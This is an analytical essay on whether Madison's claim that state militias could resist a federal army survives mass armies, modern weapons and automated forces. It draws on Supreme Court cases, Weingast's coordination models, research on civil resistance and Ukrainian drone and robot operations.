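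The Supreme Court's decision also leaves the President other ways to use soldiers inside a state. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in *Trump v. Illinois* on narrower grounds, noted that the decision does not address the Insurrection Act, a separate law that lets a President use both the Guard and the regular army against serious disorder. In his reading, it also does not affect the President's long-asserted power to protect federal property with regular troops. He thought the ruling might lead Presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less, which could bring more of the standing army into American cities even though the ruling returned guardsmen to their governors.

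## How did armies outgrow Madison's limit before automation?

The regular U.S. armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, more than forty times the largest army Madison thought the country could support. But he also expressed his limit as a share of the population, one in a hundred, and the population has grown more than a hundredfold since 1788. The active forces are now about 0.4 percent of it, less than half his limit. Between 1788 and now, however, the share rose far above that limit.

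| | Population | Under arms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's largest possible army, 1788 | 3 million | 30,000 | 1% |
| Union army, 1865 (loyal states only) | 22 million | 1 million | 4.5% |
| US armed forces, 1945 | 140 million | 12 million | 8.6% |
| US active forces, 2026 | 340 million | 1.3 million | 0.4% |

The figures for 1945 and 2026 include the navy and the air forces, which Madison's did not.

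### What lifted the limit

Adam Smith's limit rises when people can spare more for an army or when soldiers cost less. A farm family in 1788 could feed few people besides itself, but by 1940 fewer than a fifth of American workers were on farms. Car factories could also switch to making trucks and tanks.

Governments also became much better at collecting what people could spare. About 4 million Americans paid federal income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, after Congress had extended the tax to ordinary earners and made employers deduct it from wages. The government borrowed much of what taxes did not cover, and by the end of the war it owed more than the country produced in a year. Borrowing let it buy steel and food without raising the whole price in taxes at once, though it did not create more of either.

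Conscription made soldiers cheaper for the treasury, because a drafted soldier bears part of the cost himself in the wages he gives up. The economist Henry Sidgwick argued in the 1880s that a very large army would need a draft, because paying every man a market wage would require damagingly high taxes.

Even a government with enough money and men had to feed its army in the field. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that this had kept armies small. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but they had to bring food with them or take it from the surrounding farms. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command the larger armies that resulted. In 1864 a single railway line supplied General William Sherman's 100,000 men on their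 way to Atlanta. Sherman later calculated that the job would otherwise have taken 36,800 wagons, each with six mules.

The three political scientists collected figures on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In years of war, these countries had on average 1.8 percent of their people under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6 percent in the eighteenth and 1.7 percent in the nineteenth. The average doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth, mainly because of the two world wars. So countries at war were exceeding one in a hundred well before Madison wrote. Smith had meant the number of soldiers a country could employ without ruining itself, and governments at war often accept some of that damage. They also hired foreigners. Sweden's recorded share reached 19 percent in 1632, when much of its army came from other countries. Madison counted only the soldiers Americans could supply themselves,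 but a usurper with enough money could have hired foreign troops, as George III had when he hired German regiments to fight in America.

Onorato and colleagues tested whether railways made the difference by comparing each country's wartime forces before and after 1859, when France moved troops by rail on a large scale for its campaign in Italy. After that date, the share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher. They found no clear rise after 1789, although many historians trace the mass army to the French Revolution and its *levée en masse* of 1793, a decree that made the whole nation liable for war service. HistoryNet's account is a milder version of the traditional view, in which the decree was incomplete and temporary but later governments built on the idea. The two accounts are compatible if the Revolution gave governments the idea and railways made it practical.

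Across the sample, an extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Governments might have built railways because they wanted large armies, but other research suggests that those expecting war tended to take over existing lines rather than build more track. It is harder to rule out the effects of industry, schooling and population, which were all growing in the same decades. When the researchers controlled for whatever affected all the countries in a given year, railways were still linked to the number of soldiers, but not to soldiers as a share of the population. Railways probably mattered a great deal, but whether they mattered more than all the other changes is less certain.

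Mass mobilization would have greatly reduced the numerical advantage Madison expected the militias to have. He assumed that a quarter of the population could bear arms, so an army of one person in a hundred would face 24 potential opponents per soldier. In 1945 a quarter of the population was 35 million, and 12 million people were already in uniform, which left about two potential opponents per soldier. Under Lanchester's square law, each soldier would have needed to be only about four times as effective as an opponent for the army to match them, and these soldiers had tanks and bombers. But an army that large had to include much of the population Madison had expected to oppose it. The government had drafted its soldiers from every town in the country, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to enslave their own families.

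### Did mass armies win people the vote?

Some scholars think that governments had to grant political rights to raise such armies. In the fifth century BC, a Greek pamphlet on the constitution of Athens attributed the power of the city's poor to their role in rowing its warships. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reprints the abstract of a modern version by the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni. They argue that once states relied on conscripts, elites began to provide public services, took less for themselves and promoted a common national identity so that people would be willing to fight.

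There is good evidence that military service strengthened people's claims to the vote and to government benefits. In 1829, Virginians who could not vote because they owned no land pointed out that nobody had checked the muster rolls against the land books when the state needed defending. By the 1890s, pensions for Union veterans and their families took about two fifths of federal revenue. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918. The United States paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, and lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. The historian Harold James, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, concludes that both world wars widened the franchise because governments had to reward soldiers and their families.

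Many countries conscripted men without giving them a free and equal vote. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813 and until 1918 kept an electoral system that gave the rich far more weight than the poor. Japan began general conscription in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without free elections. Black Americans fought for the Union and won a constitutional right to vote in 1870, but southern states had taken it away from most of them by about 1900. They served in both world wars, yet most of those in the South still could not vote until the 1960s. White men without property, by contrast, had gained the vote in nearly every state by the 1850s, when the regular army had fewer than 20,000 men.

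The history of firearms also counts against a simple version of the argument. Major Bradley Craycraft, a US Army strategist, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026) that cheap weapons in commoners' hands made knights obsolete and forced kings to offer rights in exchange for soldiers. He begins with the English longbowmen who beat the French nobility at Agincourt in 1415, but most English farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Handheld guns became ordinary infantry weapons in Europe in the sixteenth century, and for most of the next two hundred years many European kings grew more powerful, partly because they could afford large armies of musketeers.

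The recruitment records that Onorato and colleagues assembled help explain the delay. A state that needed one or two percent of its people as soldiers could recruit men too poor to refuse the pay or hire foreigners, and it punished deserters savagely. Where it used conscription, a wealthy man could usually get an exemption or pay a substitute. These arrangements stopped working when a state wanted five or ten percent, because it also had to take men from the middle classes. On this account, ordinary people gained bargaining power when governments needed a large share of them, and the spread of guns mattered little. The timing fits this account better than one based on guns, since most of the major extensions of the vote in Europe came after the railways, but it also fits several other explanations, including the growth of cities, schools and trade unions.

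Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies put a larger share of their people under arms in wartime, by more than one percentage point. That could mean that people with votes fight more willingly, rather than that fighting won them the vote. Mass armies probably helped people who were already organized enough to press a claim, but did much less for people whom a government could draft and still ignore.

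### The return to smaller forces

The sociologist Morris Janowitz described the end of this period in *The Decline of the Mass Army* (1972). He argued that nuclear weapons and increasingly complex equipment had undermined the old system, in which a country kept a modest force in peacetime and drafted millions of civilians for a long war. Governments now wanted a smaller, professional force that was always ready. Janowitz worried that these professionals might grow apart from the society they served. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973.

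Onorato and colleagues attribute much of the decline to weapons that can hit a distant target accurately. An army with such weapons needs fewer soldiers near the enemy, and massed troops become an easy target. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would wreck their plan to push a mass army across Europe. In the data, the share of the population under arms in wartime was over one percentage point lower in countries that had acquired cruise missiles. This evidence is weaker than the railway results, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the results for acquiring nuclear weapons are similar.

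Conscription had lowered the cost of a soldier, and ending it raised the cost again. The United States now spends more than $900 billion a year on defence, or roughly $700,000 for each person on active duty, and much of that money buys equipment. Hamilton had expected the army to grow with the population, but the country instead used much of its extra wealth to make each soldier more destructive. The number of soldiers was a fair measure of an army's strength in 1788, but it is now a very poor one.

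The change also affected what soldiers could bargain for. A volunteer can demand wages, health care and college fees, but he bargains only for himself, and most families have nobody in the forces. James reports a Pentagon estimate that 71 percent of Americans aged 17 to 24 were unfit for service in 2017, and says the figure has since risen to 77 percent. A shortage of recruits ought to strengthen the position of those who qualify, but it also gives the government a reason to buy machines instead.

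Craycraft thinks machines will complete a change that the volunteer force began, by freeing governments from the need for public support in war. Kings and governments once needed people to fight, he argues, so they had to win the public over. If a government can fight with drones, voters will no longer see coffins coming home and politicians will find it easier to start wars. He still wants the armed forces to keep the machines, because he thinks they could not survive a war against a strong opponent without them. His essay offers no data, and it concerns wars abroad rather than tyranny at home. His reasoning would also apply at home if people's influence had depended on the government's need for soldiers. By 2026 that need was already small, so most Americans had little such influence left to lose.

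### Had the balance already gone?

Madison expected about seventeen militiamen for every federal soldier. The National Guard now has about 430,000 members, and there are about three people on active duty for every guardsman. Leider (2023) reports in *Deciphering the "Armed Forces of the United States"* that most commentators believe the militia largely disappeared as an institution once the Guard came under federal control. He disputes their assumption that the Constitution's militia was a set of state armies.

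Private gun owners, however, far outnumber the active forces. Surveys suggest that about three in ten American adults own a gun, which is around 80 million people, or some sixty for every active member. That ratio is more than three times the one Madison claimed. But these gun owners have no state-appointed officers, and they lack the weapons that now decide battles.

The Supreme Court considered the gap in weapons in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). By five votes to four, it struck down the capital's ban on handguns and held that the Second Amendment, which protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms", gives individuals a right to own guns for self-defence. Writing for the majority, Justice Antonin Scalia quoted Madison's half million armed citizens to show that the militia had meant all able-bodied men. He conceded that small arms, however many people owned them, might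 be useless against bombers and tanks. Modern developments had loosened the connection between the militia and the right, he wrote, but they could not change the Court's interpretation of the right. The decision therefore protects private guns whether or not they could stop an army, a question it leaves open.

David Williams, a law professor, criticised this reasoning in *Death to Tyrants* (2008). In the eighteenth century, he wrote, the gun a man kept at home was also a good military weapon. Household and military guns now differ, partly because federal law restricts machine guns and partly because manufacturers design different guns for hunting, self-defence and war. The Court protected the guns that people commonly keep at home and assumed that the government could restrict military ones. Citizens would also need to train together to resist a tyrant, but Williams thought the Court had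 no intention of protecting private armies. He concluded that the Court had preserved a theoretical right to resist tyranny that citizens could not use in practice.

Williams thought the deeper change was in the people, and he did not want to hand out machine guns. The founders had imagined citizens who shared values and would rise together, but he expected a modern rising to break up into a civil war among several groups, perhaps along racial lines. He also conceded that a citizen militia might never have been a match for a trained army. If he is right about the people, giving them better weapons would not restore the balance Madison described and might make a civil war bloodier.

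Dennis Henigan, a lawyer for a gun-control organization, argued in *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991) that Madison's militia was an instrument of state governments, not a group of private gun owners. He raised the gap in weapons mainly to discredit his opponents. He wrote that a private right to be an effective check on a modern army would have to cover machine guns and bazookas, which he considered absurd. He identified the modern militia with the National Guard, whose members do not use their own guns. His reading of *The Federalist 46* is sound, but it leaves the states relying on a force that the President can call up.

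Defenders of private arms answer that citizens need not be able to win a war. Henigan quotes the law professor Sanford Levinson, who wrote in 1989 that a government is in a weaker position if it must "calculate the possibilities of its soldiers and officials being injured or killed". Levinson admitted that armed resistance might look futile, but argued that a government expecting casualties might leave people alone.

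Judge Alex Kozinski put the case more strongly in his dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Silveira v. Lockyer* (2003), a challenge to California's assault weapons law. He called the Second Amendment "a doomsday provision", meant for a time when a government has cancelled elections and the courts can no longer stop it. He recalled that slaveholders had disarmed Black southerners, and that a few hundred Jewish fighters with a handful of weapons had held out in the Warsaw Ghetto for almost a month. He argued that six million Jews with rifles could not have been forced onto trains so easily.

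Kozinski's best evidence is that slaveholders plainly feared armed slaves. The Warsaw rising shows that a few guns can delay an army, but the Germans still destroyed the ghetto and killed or deported nearly everyone in it. Many Iraqi households owned guns under Saddam Hussein, and in March 1991 rebels, joined by mutinous soldiers, seized most of the country's provinces. Hussein's remaining troops used tanks and helicopters to crush them in the south within weeks, and he ruled for another twelve years. Deterrence is hard to test fairly, because when it works historians have no rising to study. Still, widespread gun ownership did not deter Hussein, so it cannot be enough by itself.

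These writers' views have different consequences for automation, though they were not discussing it. If bombers and tanks had already made small arms useless, citizens have no advantage in battle left to lose, and automation would matter only by removing the people who fly the bombers and drive the tanks. In Williams's view, the loss of a united people came first, and a new weapon would not change that. In Henigan's view, the important question is whether the states or the federal government would command the machines.

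Automation most weakens the view that private guns still deter a government. Levinson's calculation depends on soldiers and officials who can be hurt, and a government that sends machines puts fewer soldiers at risk. Officials, technicians and supply drivers would still be vulnerable to rifle fire, so the deterrent would weaken but not disappear. People who believe the balance survived tanks and bombers therefore have more reason to worry about automated forces than people who think it was lost long ago.

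## Did the argument depend on numbers or on cooperation?

Madison's half a million citizens could resist a federal army for three reasons. They had greater fighting strength, because many armed men can usually beat a few. They were organized, because they lived in thirteen states whose governments could raise the alarm and act together. The army also depended on people who might refuse to serve or to fire, though Madison set this aside when he supposed an army entirely devoted to the federal government. Tanks and bombers mainly reduced the citizens' fighting strength, so the argument's remaining force depends on how much organization and refusal contributed to it.

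### Why people who agree may still not resist

Madison expected federal encroachments to be "signals of general alarm". But whether a person acts on an alarm depends on what he thinks everyone else will do. The political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory of limited government on this difficulty in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens.

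The simplest version has a ruler and two citizens, a set-up that *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) also uses. If both citizens oppose a violation of their rights, the ruler loses power. If only one does, that citizen ends up worse off for resisting and the violation stands. Each citizen therefore resists only if he expects the other to. A ruler can make joint resistance less likely by robbing one citizen and sharing the proceeds with the other.

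Weingast applied the theory to the English revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the charters of towns that elected his Whig opponents, and the rival Tories, who gained from this, supported him. James II then alienated the Tories as well, and members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights that followed listed the royal acts that both parties now considered illegal.

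Madison's thirteen states would have faced the same choice. Suppose that a revolt succeeds if at least seven states join it, and that each state scores the possible results like this:

| | Seven or more states join | Fewer than seven join |
|---|---|---|
| This state joins | 10 | 0 |
| This state stays out | 8 | 4 |

A state that stays out of a successful revolt keeps its liberty, but the winners distrust it and decide the peace terms without it. The worst outcome for a state is to join a revolt that fails, because the army punishes it.

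If all thirteen states resist, a state that backs out lowers its own score from 10 to 8, even though the other twelve still win. If no state resists, a state that starts alone lowers its score from 4 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, with the same number of men and muskets in each, although every state prefers the one in which they all resist.

Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the others to do. Suppose a state thinks that each of the other twelve will join with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 45 percent, the state's expected score is 4.7 if it joins and 5.0 if it stays out, so it stays out. At 50 percent, the expected scores are 6.1 and 5.5, so it joins. If all thirteen states reason this way, a slight loss of confidence can change the outcome from every state joining to none joining.

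The example assumes that states want to be on the winning side. If the war is so damaging that each state would rather leave the fighting to the others, "all resist" is no longer stable. States drop out until exactly seven remain, and they have good reason to quarrel over which seven must fight.

### What state legislatures add

A legislature can change these expectations much more easily than a farmer can. It votes in public, so other states know where it stands. It can also promise to fight if six other states make the same promise, which removes most of the risk of fighting alone. Thirteen assemblies could exchange such promises by letter in a few weeks, as the colonies had done before the Revolution, but half a million farmers could not. This is the strongest reason for Hamilton's view that citizens needed their state governments to organize them. However, the usurper can also use public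 promises to decide which states to attack first.

*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) extends Weingast's theory to federalism. It starts from the dangers that the central government may overwhelm the states and that the states may shirk their share of common burdens such as defence. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, because a centre strong enough to make the states contribute is also strong enough to exploit them.

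In a simplified form of their model, every state pays the centre one unit a year. The centre returns a share *x* in services, and each unit it spends this way is worth *θ* units to the state. A state has reason to stay if *θx* is at least 1, which means *x* is at least 1/*θ*. The centre can keep 1 − *x* from each state every year, or it can seize the whole unit once and lose the state's payments for ever. If it values next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it will seize everything when *x* is more than *δ*. With *θ* = 2 and *δ* = 0.9, any return between 50 and 90 percent is stable.

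How much the centre returns within that range depends on what the states have agreed to punish. If they have all resolved to leave whenever it returns less than 90 percent, it will return 90 percent. If they have agreed on nothing, it may be able to return only 50 percent without being punished. De Figueiredo and Weingast think a constitution helps by defining an encroachment in advance, so that the states know when to act. The states' power in this model comes from withdrawing together rather than from fighting.

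Force matters because it increases what a state loses by leaving. If a state that leaves loses five units, which the centre collects, and *θ* and *δ* stay the same, the stable range falls to between 25 and 45 percent. Even perfectly coordinated states now get less than the worst return they could have had before. A stronger federal army therefore makes coordination less valuable, but still useful. De Figueiredo and Weingast use the power to call up state militias as an example, since it improves the common defence and also makes it harder for a state to leave. They also find that the centre will treat states unequally and take more from those least able to leave, which would suit a usurper who wanted to keep the other states quiet.

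American states have mostly lost the power to withhold money from the federal government, because it now taxes people and companies directly. *The war over federalism* (Gale and West, 2025) reports that some Democratic-led states have suggested a "soft secession", in which they would withhold tax payments to protest policies they consider unlawful. But a state could withhold little beyond the federal tax it deducts from its own employees' pay.

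### Loyalty to a state

A legislature that promises to fight can do little if its citizens ignore it. Madison assumed that citizens would care more about their state than about the federal government. The political theorist Jacob Levy has made such loyalty central to his defence of federalism. In *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), he argues that real provinces are too few, too large and too rigid to fit theories in which governments compete for residents or bring decisions closer to the people. But if federalism is meant to resist centralization, it helps for provinces to be large, permanent and able to inspire loyalty. Levy finds this idea in Montesquieu and Tocqueville as well as in *The Federalist*.

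Levy is thinking especially of provinces with their own ethnic or cultural identity. Quebec fits that much better than Ohio does, so his argument probably supports most American states less than it supports some provinces elsewhere.

State loyalty was strong in 1861. Colonel Robert E. Lee, who had opposed secession, resigned from the United States Army rather than fight against Virginia, and more than a quarter of the army's officers left to join the Confederacy.

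In *Federalism, jurisdiction, and resistance*, Levy (2017) describes states as units that can say "no" and give others who say it "a place to stand". His example is Washington State's lawsuit against President Trump's order barring travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Minnesota joined the suit, seventeen other states supported it, and a court suspended the order nationwide. The states were defending both their residents' rights and their own interests, since the ban would harm universities they ran.

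### Would the states recognize a usurper?

The coordination theory assumes that everyone can recognize a violation. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, concede that citizens usually disagree about rights and procedures, which makes spontaneous coordination "nearly impossible". States disagree too. Levy observes that whichever party holds the presidency tends to drop its federalist principles. A governor may approve of an action that he would call tyranny if the other party took it.

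The Guard disputes of 2025 divided the states in this way. *States are now the check on America's executive* (Klas, 2025) reports that twenty-two states backed the District of Columbia's challenge to a deployment there, and that twenty-three joined Illinois in opposing the one in Chicago. Counting Illinois, twenty-four of the fifty states opposed the Chicago deployment, two short of a majority. In the thirteen-state example, a state that approves of the federal action does not want the revolt to succeed, so exchanging letters will not persuade it to join. If seven states approve, the other six cannot win even if they act in unison.

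Illinois could go to court, so it did not need a majority of the states. Mittal and Weingast argue that the Supreme Court can help citizens coordinate by stating publicly what the Constitution forbids. A widely accepted ruling can lead people on both sides to recognize a violation they had disputed. But the Illinois ruling ended the deployment because the President complied. If he had refused, the states would still have had to decide whether to act together.

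Fear makes agreement harder. According to Mittal and Weingast, people who feel threatened by the government in power may support a coup to protect themselves, as many did in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. A constitution lasts longer if it protects what powerful groups value most, because losing an election then frightens them less. In a later article, *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013), they conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 "but for the issue of slavery". That exception is serious for Madison's argument because slavery divided the states over whose rights the federal government was violating, and a shared constitution did not stop them from going to war.

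### When soldiers refuse

An army can also fail because its soldiers refuse to fight, as Theodore Sedgwick suggested in 1788. Madison did not rely on this argument, though modern uprisings suggest it is a strong one.

Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, found that major nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. They argue that unarmed movements attract more people and are more likely to win over the government's supporters, including its soldiers. Levine, in notes on their later book of the same title, reports that 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections from the security forces.

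Fighting strength cannot explain these successes. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, which summarizes Chenoweth's later findings, about 2 percent of the population joined the average movement in the 1980s. That is only twice the largest army Madison thought a country could support, and most of these people had no weapons. They could not have won if the soldiers had been willing to keep shooting.

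The same findings suggest that the states might have kept the federal army united by sending Madison's militia against it. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that an armed campaign gives the government a justification for violence and is less likely to persuade its soldiers to change sides. A soldier facing half a million armed men has to fight for his life, whatever he thinks of his orders.

Soldiers also face a coordination problem. A man who refuses orders alone can expect arrest or worse, but if his whole regiment refuses, its officers can do little. A large crowd may help soldiers coordinate by giving each one a reason to think others will hesitate too.

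In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth said that about 50 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded over the century, but only 33 percent had in the latest eight years of data, which ran to 2017. Peace Magazine gives a similar figure for the period since 2010 and puts the success rate of violent campaigns at only 8 percent. Nonviolent campaigns therefore still succeeded about four times as often as violent ones, compared with about twice as often before.

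Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's finding that mass killings of nonviolent movements had become less frequent, so greater government brutality alone does not explain why these movements were winning less often. Smaller crowds may be part of the explanation. Average participation reached 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and then fell to 1.3 percent, according to Peace Magazine. This would fit the idea that soldiers respond to the size of a crowd, but a movement with a weaker cause would also attract fewer people and win less often.

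### Do defections bring rulers down?

Soldiers tend to abandon a ruler who is about to fall, so their defection may be a symptom of his collapse as much as a cause. An economic crisis can both bring protesters into the streets and leave the army unpaid. Organizers may also choose peaceful methods where they already expect soldiers to hold back. We cannot tell these possibilities apart by comparing success rates.

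The fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines shows that military defections and popular protest can encourage each other. In February 1986, after a fraudulent election, Marcos discovered that officers allied with his defence minister were planning a coup. The minister and a senior general then mutinied with a few hundred soldiers. Huge crowds came out to protect them, marines in armoured vehicles would not drive through the crowds, and within days most of the armed forces had changed sides.

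A few soldiers refusing orders is not enough to stop a government that can replace them. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against demonstrators in Beijing. The government arrested him, gave his troops another commander and brought in more units. In early June the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square.

Comparing countries that recruited their soldiers differently before a crisis gives somewhat better evidence. In January 2011 Egypt's army, which consisted largely of conscripts, announced that it would not use force against protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak fell eleven days later. Bahrain's Sunni royal family ruled a mostly Shia population and had filled much of its security forces with Sunnis from abroad. Those forces fired on protesters, Saudi troops arrived to support them, and the monarchy survived. A ruler who hires foreigners probably expects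 trouble already, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recruitment. But the choice of soldiers very likely made some difference, and rulers have long acted as though it does.

### Superior weapons and obedient soldiers

Suppose a federal army of human soldiers had weapons so good that no number of militiamen could defeat it. Madison's numerical argument would then fail, and any plan for the states to fight together would be useless. A state that joined an armed revolt would achieve nothing, whatever the other twelve did. But legislatures could still go to court, deny help to federal officers, and tell soldiers that their orders were unlawful. Some soldiers might listen. Marcos fell because the Philippine army stopped obeying him, though nobody had defeated it in battle.

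Suppose instead that the force needs no willing soldiers but has only 30,000 fighting units, each about as effective as a regular soldier of 1788. Neither appeals to conscience nor crowds could win it over. The states would lose the valuable help of soldiers who might refuse orders, but their militias would still outnumber the force by seventeen to one, and their legislatures could still bring the militias together.

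Madison's argument applies whether a federal army obeys out of devotion or because it is made up of machines. But it depends on the army being limited to 30,000, and that limit was based on the cost of keeping human soldiers.

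## What changes when an army no longer needs many people?

Under Madison's limit, a country with *P* inhabitants can keep at most *P*/100 soldiers, because everyone else has to feed, clothe and pay them. The size of an automated force, in which machines do most of the work that once needed soldiers, depends on the budget instead. A government that spends *B* dollars on machines costing *c* dollars each gets *N* = *B*/*c* machines, and population affects that number only through the taxes people pay. The machines still need people to operate, maintain and supply them, and if each machine needs *h* people, the whole force needs *hN*.

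### Half a million machines

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a federal government spends $10 billion on armed ground robots at $20,000 each. That is roughly what simple ground robots cost in Ukraine. Kyiv Post reported a base price of about $22,000 for the robots of one Ukrainian brigade, and Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* gives about $20,000 for a mine-clearing model. The government gets 500,000 machines, as many as Madison's militia had men. The number of people it needs depends on *h*:

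| People per machine | People needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500,000 | Nearly twice the active US forces today |
| 1 | 500,000 | Madison's whole militia |
| 0.1 (one per ten machines) | 50,000 | Less than twice Madison's largest army |
| 0.01 (one per hundred machines) | 5,000 | Fewer than the US Army had in 1832 |

Ten billion dollars is about 1 percent of what the United States spends on defence. Even at ten times that price, the machines would cost about a ninth of defence spending.

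The people cost far more than the machines. If each person costs $100,000 a year, and the same $10 billion must cover the machines and a year of crew costs, the government can afford about 19,000 machines with five people per machine. Halving the price of a machine adds fewer than 400. Cutting the crew to one person raises the total to 83,000, and using one person per hundred machines raises it to 476,000.

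A government needs willing people as well as money. If each machine needs *h* people and only *W* are willing to serve, the government can use at most *W*/*h* machines, however rich it is. In Madison's army, *W* is a hundredth of the population, and *h* is 1 because each soldier carries one musket. His 30,000 soldiers could run only 6,000 machines if each machine needed five people, but 3 million if one person could run a hundred. A usurper is likely to be shorter of willing people than of money, so a fall in the number of people per machine matters more politically than a fall in price.

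In some ways, the illustration makes a robot army look easier to build and maintain than it would be. A $20,000 robot is often little more than a tracked cart, and a weapon adds to the price. Fighting also destroys robots quickly. If the average machine lasted a month, keeping half a million in the field would cost $10 billion every month. Factory capacity is another limit. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute, and at that rate half a million would take 33 years. The United States could build them faster if it chose to, but expanding production would take time.

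### How many people does a machine need in 2026?

The best evidence comes from Ukraine, which is short of infantry and has used machines wherever it can. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only aerial and ground drones. *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* reports that the attack involved around 30 drones and just under 100 soldiers, including planners and support staff. Each drone had its own pilot. At that ratio of about three people per machine, half a million machines would need more than 1.5 million people.

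The drones cleared a trench. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* describes a similar attack the following summer by another unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade. The brigade's infantry had been unable to storm a Russian dugout, so an aerial drone and then a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew it up. Two survivors threw out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender.

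Ground robots have since become common. The Insider reports 2,900 missions in November 2025, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August 2026. Few of these missions involve fighting. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations of the wounded, and only 2 percent are combat.

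Armed robots have had mixed results in Ukraine. In late 2025, one with a heavy machine gun held a section of the front for 45 days, according to Kyiv Post. A year later, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

A single robot can occupy several people. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes a supply run by the 92nd Assault Brigade in which one man took the robot closer to the front by van, another drove it by remote control, and a third navigated. The unit's engineers needed about a week to adapt each new robot to conditions at the front. Because Russian jamming often blocks GPS, crews steer by watching video from an aerial drone. The same crew then had to send out a second robot to tow home one that had broken down.

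RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that ground robots do not drastically reduce the personnel an army needs, because most still have a remote operator. Ukraine wants the robots because the operator survives when one is destroyed. But they can also save labour. Carrying 500 kilograms to a forward position can take up to ten soldiers, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, while one robot can carry the same load several times in a night. A robot with a crew of four or five might therefore replace a much larger number of porters.

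Drones have not made armies smaller so far. Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, estimated that Russia had 86,000 people working on unmanned systems at the start of 2026 and 114,000 by early May. He expected 168,000 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (2026). These are Ukrainian estimates of an enemy force, and Brovdi warned that some might be wrong.

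Much of this labour is behind the front. Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* lists 124 signallers, mechanics, medics, ammunition handlers and other support staff in a unit with 54 teams flying kamikaze drones. "People per machine" means something different for these drones because each one flies only once. A team may use 10 to 15 of them in a day, so the army needs people for each flight and has hardly any machines to maintain afterwards.

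Software is reducing the number of people needed to operate drones and gun robots. The founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, said its software had cut the team for a drone mission from nine people to three, according to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a unit in which one pilot handles up to five heavy bomber drones, taking control of each for a few minutes to line up its strike. Stationary gun robots can watch for movement by themselves, so one operator can cover three or four sectors of the front, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026).

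These figures mostly cover the people at the controls. Others still have to charge the batteries, load the bombs and drive the van. A human also decides when the gun robots fire. If a round jams, the robot can't fire until someone reaches it or, on some models, clears the jam remotely. One Ukrainian officer warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed. Ground robots are especially hard to automate because cratered dirt tracks have no lane markings, and one manufacturer lets its machines drive themselves only across short stretches where the radio link fails.

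In some jobs, armies already need less than one pilot per machine, but whole operations probably still need more than one person per machine. One person per hundred machines remains hypothetical. A government could reach that ratio without better weapons if software did the flying and driving and other machines did the loading and repairs.

### The Pentagon's plans

The United States is reorganizing its forces around unmanned weapons. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026)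 reports that the Pentagon wants the command operating by 1 October 2027 and intends to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January.

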